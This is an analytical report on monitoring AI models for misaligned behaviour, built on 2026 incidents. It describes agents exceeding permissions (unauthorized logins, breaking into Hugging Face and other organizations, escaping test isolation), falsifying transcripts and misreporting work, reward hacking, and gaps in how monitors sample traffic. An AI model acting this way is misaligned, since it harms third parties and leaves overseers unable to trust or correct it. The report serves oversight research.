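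Misuse monitoring also focuses on accounts and the people behind them. In its September threat report, Anthropic assigns "Generative Threat Group" labels to the actors it has observed abusing AI. Tracking actors makes sense for misuse, because one group may send thousands of requests through connected accounts. But a model's disposition is part of the model, so every customer is exposed to it.

Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and 50,000 customers each run 200 sessions a month. There will be about 1,000 incidents among the 10 million sessions. If the incidents are independent, about 980 customers will have exactly one, and only about 10 will have two or more. A system that searches for accounts with repeated flags would find those 10 and probably treat them as unrelated. The affected customers have nothing in common except the model. Counting flags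 by model version would make the pattern much easier to see, if the monitor had flagged the incidents.

Misuse is usually handled with a ban, which removes a malicious customer but leaves the model unchanged. If the model was at fault, it will continue to serve everyone else with the same disposition. The developer may also lose contact with the person who could best explain what the agent was supposed to do. As a milder measure, OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This still depends on suspecting the user, so it is unlikely to help if a trusted user makes a harmless request and the model carries it out in a harmful way.

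Blocking a harmful action can protect people even when a ban would not, but it doesn't correct the model either. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights (the numbers learned in training), according to ai.rud.is. Fable has broader blocking classifiers, which may prevent it from completing an attack that Mythos could complete, but both would share any tendency to attempt one. The developer would have to retrain the model to change that tendency, so the people who train it would need to hear about the attempt.

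Misuse monitors can also miss a model acting on its own because they lack a record of what the agent was allowed to do. They seldom need this information, because their categories cover things that hardly any customer may do. The developer's log has the prompts and responses, but the agent's permissions may be in the customer's access settings, a contract, or a conversation between two colleagues. Even monitors aimed at agents can lack this information. Anthropic runs two automated monitors on its internal traffic. One reads only what the model wrote, so the instructions are available to it only if the model happens to repeat them. The other also reads the prompt, but it samples 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents and only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools.

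Misuse investigators expect users to disguise their requests and identities, but they generally accept the model's output as honest evidence of what happened. They also use models to summarize and label traffic. If the model under suspicion does this work, its summaries and labels need an independent check. The mislabeled transcripts that Lynch and colleagues describe show one way a monitoring system could fail, but they come from simulations and are not evidence that this happens in real systems. The chain of thought may also become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

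Treating the user as the suspect also affects how developers measure harm. Anthropic's threat report estimates "uplift", meaning how much more harm somebody caused with AI than they would have without it. This is a sensible measure of misuse, but it assumes that a person wanted the harm. When an agent deletes a customer's files on its own initiative, there is no attacker for the model to have helped.

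### One request, two monitors

An example shows how these differences add up. Suppose a customer who runs an online shop asks an agent to get a failing test suite to pass. A test suite is a set of automatic checks that software works. The customer gives the agent access to the shop's code and a practice database, and tells it to use nothing else.

The tests fail because the practice database lacks a table. While searching the code, the agent comes across a colleague's password for the live database, which holds real orders. It logs in with the password, copies the missing table into the practice database, runs the tests, and reports that they all pass.

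The misuse monitor first checks the request, which fits no harmful category. It then checks the agent's output, which contains ordinary database commands and a true statement about the tests. The account has no earlier flags. The monitor therefore classifies this as normal programming work, which is correct as a judgment about the customer.

The misalignment monitor reads the same session alongside the customer's instructions. The customer allowed the agent to use two resources, the code and the practice database, but it used a third. It logged in with someone else's password, without permission from that person or the customer. The monitor also compares the final report with the agent's steps and finds that the report omits the login. It concludes that the agent exceeded its permissions and gave the customer an incomplete account of its work.

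| | Misuse monitor | Misalignment monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The request, the output and the account's history | The instructions, the permissions and the full trajectory |
| Compares | Content with a list of prohibited uses | Each action with what the customer allowed, and the report with the actions |
| Concludes | Ordinary programming by a customer in good standing | An unauthorized login that the agent did not report |
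| Likely response | None | Alert the customer, who can change the password, and send the case to the people who train the model |

Suppose the customer had told the agent that it could use the colleague's password and that the colleague had agreed. The misuse monitor's result would be the same, because the category of the request and the content of the commands would not have changed. The misalignment monitor, however, should no longer flag the login.

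A sensitive misuse monitor might raise an alarm in the original case, since attackers often search for passwords too. But the alarm would help only if the reviewer considered that the model might be at fault. A reviewer looking for a malicious customer would find a shop owner with broken tests and might mark the alarm as false. If the developer then used that verdict to adjust the classifier, it would be less likely to flag the same behavior again. A less careful reviewer might ban the shop owner, who was the victim.

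### Where misuse monitors can still help

A cyberattack classifier can detect an attack whether a user or the model started it. If it can also block the action, it can prevent the damage before anyone works out who was responsible. OpenAI's claim that it strengthened protections against both misuse and misalignment is therefore reasonable for conspicuous cyber actions.

Some misbehavior by agents has closely resembled human crime. In one of AISI's tests of frontier models in July 2026, an agent registered accounts over Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and submitted a bug fix containing a hidden malware installer to a public software project. It then used a second account to fake approval for the change. A cybercrime investigator would recognize all of these steps, and a good classifier for malware or supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, would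 have a reasonable chance of flagging them.

Misuse monitoring also covers some cases in which the customer is innocent. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen intruders use a stolen account or API key to attack the customer's own systems, data or employees, and it caught several of these attacks only by analyzing many requests together. An agent that turned against its own user might leave similar evidence, because in both cases the harm to the customer would come from the customer's own account. Developers could therefore use some of the same detection methods if their reviewers considered the model, as well as an intruder, as a possible cause.

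A misuse classifier that needs little compute also has the advantage of checking every request as it arrives, while a misalignment monitor that needs more may check only a sample. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all took place in traffic that its monitor sampled at 0.2%. Even a classifier with the wrong categories might catch more attacks than a better-suited monitor that checks so little of the traffic.

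Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during tests. As is usual in cyber evaluations, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. AISI's tests also removed the normal safeguards, so none of these incidents show whether released classifiers would have caught the agents. Running the recorded sessions through those classifiers and counting how many they flag would test the argument directly, although only for misbehavior that resembles an attack.

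Anthropic's August report lists eight ways misalignment could contribute to a catastrophe (reproduced with comments in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*), and some of them could resemble an attack. A model that copied itself out of the developer's control and kept running would probably have to do things that a cyber classifier could recognize. The classifier might also recognize a model hiding a backdoor, or secret means of access, in a program, though a subtle backdoor can look like a careless mistake. An attempt to undermine research at another AI company might be visible if it involved hacking.

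Other pathways on the list have little in common with known abuse. A model could deliberately do poor work on safety research, distort a particular result, put bad examples into a later model's training data, or give a government misleading advice. None of these activities has to break a rule about harmful content. Most are dangerous only because the people relying on the model believe it is doing its job.

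The overlap also leaves out many less dramatic cases. An agent that edits a test so that it passes, claims to have finished work it never started, or deletes more than it should is unlikely to set off a malware classifier. These failures usually do less damage than a cyberattack, but they may be far more common. They could also be early evidence of a disposition that would be more serious in a more capable model or one with wider access, and a developer that learns only about attacks will miss that evidence.

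Even for attacks, the overlap is weakest where customers have permission to do dangerous work. Security companies hire people to break into systems to find weaknesses and repair them, and an agent that helps with this will issue attack commands as part of its normal work. A developer may exempt such customers from some classifiers. If the agent then moves from the client's server to another company's, its commands may look the same, and only the terms of the engagement show that the second server was off limits. A classifier for attacks would flag the work on both servers or, if the customer is exempt, on neither.

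Developers also have to avoid blocking too much legitimate work. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5.5 system card that it is trying to reduce its cyber classifiers' false alarms. Security staff need to test passwords and administrators need to delete files, but an agent that exceeds its permissions often uses the same commands. As a classifier flags less routine administration, it may also become less likely to detect an agent doing that work without authorization.

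### Attributing an action to the user or the model

A monitor that reads both the instructions and the actions still has to decide who is at fault for a bad outcome. Sheahan distinguishes users' violations of OpenAI's usage policies from models' violations of the company's rules for model behavior. This distinction is useful but hard to apply when the instructions are vague, come from an outsider, or are false.

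Vague instructions make it unclear what the agent was allowed to do. If the shop owner had written "get the tests to pass, whatever it takes", he might have meant only that the agent should work for as long as necessary, or he might have been happy for it to use any password it found. A monitor has to rely on some assumption about what a reasonable customer would accept. If it is too strict, it will flag agents for useful initiative, and if it is too lenient, it will excuse nearly anything that helps finish the task. The customer can explain afterwards what he meant, but his answer may depend on whether he liked the result.

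Prompt injection adds a third party, such as an outsider who plants a note in the shop's code telling AI agents to use the colleague's password. A monitor that treated the note as part of the customer's instructions would wrongly classify the login as authorized. Recording the source of each instruction would show that the customer had never approved it. This record would also help the developer choose a remedy. A model that followed the note would need training to ignore commands in untrusted material, whereas a model that used the password unprompted would need training to respect its permissions.

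False instructions make misbehavior even harder to detect, because the agent may do exactly what it was told. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. An attack that was part of the exercise according to the instructions was in fact an intrusion into somebody else's computer. A monitor that checks only whether actions follow instructions could therefore fail to flag a real attack.

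The mistake in the setup does not necessarily excuse the model. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar quotes the company's account of one case. Mythos 5 correctly recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The evaluators gave it false information, but it also had evidence against what they told it. Reasonable people could divide the responsibility differently, and the remedy depends on how they do. Better isolation would prevent the same accident, while better training might make a model stop when its instructions conflict with the evidence.

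A malicious customer can deliberately create much the same record as an honest mistake would. He might tell an agent that a company's server is part of a training exercise and ask it to break in. The log would contain a false statement about the environment followed by a real attack. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need evidence from outside the session, such as who owned the server and whether the customer had used this excuse before. Account history is useful here, though it is of little use in detecting a model's disposition.

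The customer and the developer may also have reasons to shift the blame. A customer who ordered an attack can claim that the agent exceeded its instructions, and a developer may find it less embarrassing to blame an abusive customer than to report a misaligned model. Neither can easily check the other's account under the newer privacy systems.

A reviewer who decides that the model was at fault still has to decide whether it was misaligned. Anthropic's August report, which thezvi quotes, defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation". Roughly, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. Honest mistakes don't count. Under this definition, fully understanding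 the situation might require tools for reading a model's internal workings that do not yet exist. A reviewer cannot apply the definition with a log alone, though it may be the right concept for a philosopher or a risk analyst.

A model can also cause serious harm without meeting the definition. Thezvi relays an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which a model carelessly starts other agents, which then misbehave. He argues that much of the harm in the Hugging Face incident, in which agents from an OpenAI test attacked another company, was likewise incidental to what the agents were trying to do. It is therefore more practical for a monitor to look for unauthorized conduct first and leave the model's internal state for a later investigation.

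That investigation needs records, which Anthropic lacked when one of its employees gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started subagents with a setting that skips permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, which would not count as misalignment under Anthropic's definition. But according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic cannot confirm this because its monitoring covered neither the employee's session nor the subagents.

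## How have real cases of models acting on their own come to light?

Most publicly known cases of models acting on their own came to light by some means other than misuse monitoring. This is consistent with the idea that misuse monitors tend to miss such cases, but it isn't a fair test of the monitors. The most serious cases mostly happened in evaluations or training, where developers had left out many of the safeguards they apply to customers' traffic. Cases from customers' use are mostly less severe and less well documented.

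### Early signs of the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents got online, shared information with each other, and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to attack the company.

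OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces this behavior to training runs in May. Some agents could not complete their tasks because files were missing. They began leaving notes for each other in an internal service that supplied their software packages, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not stop the activity, and agents kept using the board through June.

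On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The responders had found the right source but underestimated what they had found.

The package service then failed on July 4 under the volume of agent activity. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7, and by the end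 of the next day the agents were back on the internet and had built a new board.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasizes that OpenAI knew of the internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Both descriptions are fair, but "OpenAI knew" needs qualifying because the people who had seen the message board were not those deciding whether to restart the tests. OpenAI's own accounts differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says "could have".

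### How two companies connected the attack to OpenAI

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13 and ran commands on 41 of its production servers. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. It uses a language model to sort through signals from its security systems, and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, correctly attributed the attack to autonomous agents, but the company did not yet know which model they used or who was running them.

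Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. The agents that carried out the attack had been running without such safeguards.

On July 17, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials. The alert concerned a series of actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure. These actions had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and at first nothing suggested that the two were connected.

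On July 20, investigators linked the agents to the intrusion when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

OpenAI took nine days from the first breach, and about eight weeks from its staff's first sighting, to learn that its agents had attacked another company. It might have taken longer if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face might have identified the source from the address it had found, but it had not done so publicly when OpenAI contacted it.

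### Whether the usual safeguards would have caught it

At the time, OpenAI's misalignment monitors checked the chain of thought in many of its main training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but they did not run on these evaluations. The incident is therefore evidence of a gap in coverage, not of monitors missing misbehavior in the activity they covered. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But an earlier page might not have been enough, since responders had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

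The evaluations also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to customers' use. OpenAI has since found in tests that its cyber classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. This is only partly reassuring, because ExploitGym asks the model to hack, so the classifiers would have flagged the assigned exercises too.

OpenAI's "auto-review" is closer to a misalignment monitor. In this mode of Codex, the company's coding product, a second model checks actions that need special permission before they run. It can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary tests on some of the recorded sessions, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI recommends this mode but doesn't require it, so it protects only the customers who use it. The tests used sessions that OpenAI already knew to be dangerous, so they didn't measure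 how many false alarms auto-review would raise in ordinary work.

OpenAI also reran a version of the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is evidence about prevention rather than detection, but it suggests that the behavior may be much rarer in customers' use than in the tests. The finding is preliminary and favors OpenAI's own products.

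### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

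Many of these agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the exercises, but they expected the scorer to also check how they got those answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

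The agents' reasoning contained plain evidence of misbehavior. Some agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks, others refused to take part, and one described what it saw on the board as "clearly infrastructure hacking". Because a person or monitor reading these transcripts would not have needed to infer a hidden motive, the incident is a relatively easy case for chain-of-thought monitoring and a poor guide to how monitors would handle a model that conceals its reasoning.

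However, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the command shown was not the command that ran. The falsification was small in scale and aimed at the automated scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if they concern different records or different attempts. The discrepancy matters because finding misbehavior by searching logs afterwards depends on the logs being accurate.

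METR could not check everything. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives the official range as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from July 7 or later. There was so much text that the researchers had AI agents do much of the analysis, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

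METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation or the earlier training incidents. METR therefore provides independent evidence of what the agents did, but the public depends on OpenAI's own account of who at the company saw the warnings and why they did not act.

### Cases that developers found in old logs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three of the four cases mentioned earlier in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, provided the test environments.

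The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone undetected for about three months or more. They involved six of the reviewed runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Reading a few runs at random would probably have missed them all, but Anthropic was looking for a specific sign, access to the internet. Such a search works well for that sign but much less well for misbehavior that nobody has thought to look for. The fourth case came to light after the July count.

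Anthropic notified all three organizations on July 27. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion. In one case, Claude had published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to Claude. An outside company can stop a harmful action without learning that an AI model was responsible, and the model's developer may then hear nothing about it.

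Anthropic says the safeguards it left out of these tests would have blocked the behavior. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude's instructions contained false information. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the intrusions at the time, and the company acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

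OpenAI's investigation also uncovered misconduct in old training logs. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got hold of the original and copied it. The training system rewarded the copy as a success, so the cheating wasn't visible in the agent's score. OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors to search for similar behavior and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. It had already used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors' recall for this kind of behavior, so the search doesn't show whether they would have found the evidence without those lessons.

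ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Meta also later said its AI systems had gone rogue. Test agents at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) exceeded their instructions as well, though AISI had deliberately given them internet access. According to Scientific American, AISI had no purpose-built monitoring to watch these tests in real time.

### Cases reported by users and other people affected

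Customers see models misbehave in settings that developers may not monitor, and some post about it. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such posts from X for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organization in London. They looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behavior that might be covert or misaligned but not both.

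The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI and words suggesting scheming or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A cheap language model discarded most of them, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Removing duplicates and cases from experiments left 698 incidents.

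Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. A 5 means that a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one, but the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor, or there is some doubt about the report's credibility. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more. The incidents are therefore better treated as leads than as confirmed cases of scheming.

To test the scoring, the researchers compared Claude's ratings of 52 posts with those of two human experts. Claude agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to detect a small error rate, and even a small rate matters because so few posts qualified. If Claude had wrongly given a 5 to just 0.25% of the posts that did not deserve one, it would have produced about 456 false reports, about half of the 895.

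The highest-scoring incident involved an agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The incident came to public attention because Shambaugh, who was not a customer of the agent's developer, wrote about it. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behavior. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also mention an incident with Replit's coding agent that first became known through X and forced the company to update the agent.

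Such a collection can reveal behavior that developers have not reported, but it gives a distorted picture of how often it happens. An incident has to pass through several filters before researchers can count it:

incidents found = incidents × share noticed × share posted with evidence × share the search finds

Suppose there are 10,000 incidents. Users notice half of them and post evidence of 1% of those, and the search finds half of the posts. The collection would contain 25 incidents. If users became twice as willing to post, it would contain 50, even though the models had not changed. If a model hid its misconduct successfully, users would notice almost none of it, and the count would be close to zero.

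The filters also favor some users and some failures over others. X has many software professionals and people interested in AI safety, who are more likely to recognize odd behavior by an agent and think it worth posting. An employee at a bank is less likely to publish a screenshot of confidential work. A deleted folder is easier to show clearly in a post than slightly worse advice. Some posts may also be jokes, exaggerations or doctored screenshots, although the researchers instructed Claude to score these lower.

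These biases make it hard to interpret the paper's most striking result, that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of the subject does not fully explain the increase. But the researchers did not adjust for growth in agent use. If use grew fivefold, the rate of misbehavior may not have changed.

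News-based databases have other biases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that journalists prefer novel or emotional stories and those with measurable harm, so they easily overlook technical incidents that do little damage. Reports can also take months to enter a database. The researchers compare their approach to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. No single report is fully reliable, but a sudden cluster can help investigators decide where to look.

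METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller collection of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and took 24 from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's system cards. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 occurred in real use, though not necessarily by customers.

None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if developers had applied it. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because if an agent had erased the record of what it did, probably no one would have written up the case. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to report.

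### Counting the discoveries

The table includes only cases with a public account of how they came to light. "Customer use" here means any real use outside the company that developed the model.

| Case | Setting | What the model did | Who noticed first, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Training | Exchanged notes and reached the internet without permission | Staff, who saw it happening | About two weeks from the first message |
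| OpenAI, before the July attack | Training | Cheated by tampering with the systems around its tasks | OpenAI, in a later log review | Until after the July attack |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Evaluation | Took over an internal service | OpenAI, through security alerts | One day to the first alert, nine to finding the takeover |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Evaluation | Broke into another company | The victim, through its own security monitoring | Up to five days; nine for OpenAI |
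| OpenAI's infrastructure, July 2026 | Evaluation | Attacked the developer's own systems | OpenAI, through a security alert | Ten days from the first attempt |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 (three cases) | Evaluation | Broke into three organizations | Anthropic, in a later log review | Three months or more for the earliest |
| Matplotlib | Customer use | Publicly attacked a person who had rejected its work | The victim, who wrote about it | Unknown |
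| Replit | Customer use | Misbehaved in a way that led Replit to update its agent | A user, through a post on X | Unknown |

There are ten cases, counting Anthropic's three incidents separately. Four came to light through later log reviews, two through ordinary security alerts, two through outside victims, one through staff and one through users. Neither misuse monitoring nor live misalignment monitoring was the first to detect any of them.

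Misuse monitoring found none of the ten cases, but this is weaker evidence against it than it appears. Eight of the cases come from training or evaluations, and developers had deliberately turned off the relevant classifiers in the evaluations. Only two come from customers' use. Even if those two were a random sample, a method that makes half of all discoveries would have a one-in-four chance of finding neither.

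Both cases became known through public posts, so they are not a random sample. If a developer's monitor stops an agent before it does any damage, the customer may never learn of it, and the developer has little reason to publish the case. The table also has no cases from use by developers' own staff, where OpenAI concentrated its misalignment monitoring before July. Incidents have happened there too, and OpenAI paused internal deployment of a long-running model because of them.

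The ten cases are also not independent. Five belong to the same chain of events at OpenAI, and Anthropic found its three because that chain became public. The ten amount to only about four separate stories, too few to compare the success rates of different methods or to estimate how often models misbehave when customers use them.

The cases do support some narrower conclusions, because a single good example can disprove a general assurance. A developer can have detailed logs of a serious intrusion for months without anyone noticing the intrusion. An alert can reach the right people and still not stop an agent if those people treat the agent's behavior as a normal part of a test. Developers also cannot rely on victims to tell them about intrusions. Three organizations are known to have been broken into and have had their experience made public, and only Hugging Face had noticed.

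## What does searching real chats for model failures find?

Searching real chats mostly finds small, fairly common failures, such as false claims of finished work and overconfident answers. Developers search stored conversations for the model's faults instead of the user's. They can find bad experiences that public posts rarely describe, where the user complained only to the chatbot or not at all.

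### Starting from unhappy users

In her study of ChatGPT, the source of the spreadsheet macro example, Sheahan assumes that users react when a model lets them down, even if they don't say so directly. A reasoning model, which she calls an AI judge, reads stored conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It looks for signs that the user's mood is getting worse, so nobody has to specify in advance which failures to look for. It then considers whether the assistant did something that could have caused the change and explains what went wrong, with quotes as evidence. Judges can also score the severity of each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7, and they group similar cases to reveal patterns.

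Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This helps a developer decide where to look first, but it doesn't mean that most violations are in those conversations. If the mood worsens in a share d of all conversations, and violations are twice as common there as elsewhere, then:

share of violations in those conversations = 2d ÷ (1 + d)

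If d is 10%, the search covers only about 18% of the conversations with violations. Sheahan doesn't report d or the overall rate of violations, so we can't tell from the study how often ChatGPT misbehaves. Conversation length may also explain part of the twofold difference, since a long conversation gives the user more time to become annoyed and the model more chances to break a rule.

The failures are varied. One user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicenter was. The assistant used out-of-date sources, named the wrong earthquake, and stuck to its answer when the user questioned it. In another conversation, the assistant repeatedly guaranteed that its prompts would get past a content filter, but they didn't. The assistant also annoyed a user by ending eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help.

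Some of these failures began with a questionable request. One user asked how to make a girl they were interested in cry, and the assistant suggested increasingly harsh ways to do it. Sheahan counts this as a model failure because the Model Spec says not to engage in negativity toward individuals. But the model didn't initiate the misbehavior, since the user asked for it.

Sheahan treats another case differently, calling it a fortunate catch. A user asked the assistant to rewrite a message begging someone for a gift card. Requests for money in an intimate context are typical of romance scams, in which a criminal feigns affection for profit. The assistant had earlier advised against asking for money, but then wrote a polished appeal. The judge flagged the conversation because it treated the distress described in the pleas as a possible sign that the user was really upset.

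If the user meant to deceive the recipient, OpenAI would regard the case as human misuse and might act against the account. Sheahan thinks the assistant probably did not violate the Model Spec, although this depends on whether the user had revealed an intention to scam. Whether the fault is the user's or the model's determines who at OpenAI should handle the case, but both can be at fault in the same conversation, for example when a user is running a scam and the model ignores a clear warning sign.

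The search also depends on a capable judge. Sheahan compared three OpenAI models as judges on an expert-labeled test set. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1, both at estimating severity and on F1 score, which combines precision and recall. OpenAI had released o1 only about a year earlier, so this kind of search had recently become practical. More capable judges may find more failures, but the models they check are also improving.

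As a further check, the judges compared conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and identified differences that OpenAI already knew about from users and its own tests. For example, they found GPT-5 less colloquial and less prone to untrue statements than GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the judges detect real differences in behavior, but weaker evidence that they can find faults nobody has noticed, because there is no independent list to check those against.

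### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI also uses real conversations to test models before release. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and graders count the familiar kinds. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers apply the same graders to its real traffic and compare the results with the forecast from the pre-release test.

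The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracks 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful effects on vulnerable users, and the other nine concern misalignment or awareness of being tested. The table shows the rates for eight of these nine, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| What the model did | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
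|---|---|---|---|
| Stated something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claimed to have finished a task or answered a question when it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presented uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstated or invented the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Used the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
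| Claimed first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Asked for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claimed to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The most common of these occurred about once in every 310 replies. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2, but wrongly predicted that it would state fewer things it had reason to think were false. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several models was off by a factor of 1.5.

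When the rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it was not significantly better than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. The researchers registered these forecasts in advance, then revised them after the model's release but before looking at the results.

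An accurate forecast doesn't show that the graders are right, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the result. If they missed half of all false claims in both, the two figures could still agree. Many of the graders' judgments also depend on the model's chain of thought, as the first row of the table shows. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would appear to make fewer knowingly false statements without becoming more honest.

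### Calculator hacking

"Calculator hacking" (fifth row of the table) first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, and it had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the company's charts for the GPT-5 series.

A user would have had little reason to notice the behavior. The answer to a sum can be correct wherever the model calculated it, so the conversation need not contain any complaint or change of mood. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found the behavior before release. They describe this result as limited evidence because the audit has detected only one fault, a relatively common one, and they know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

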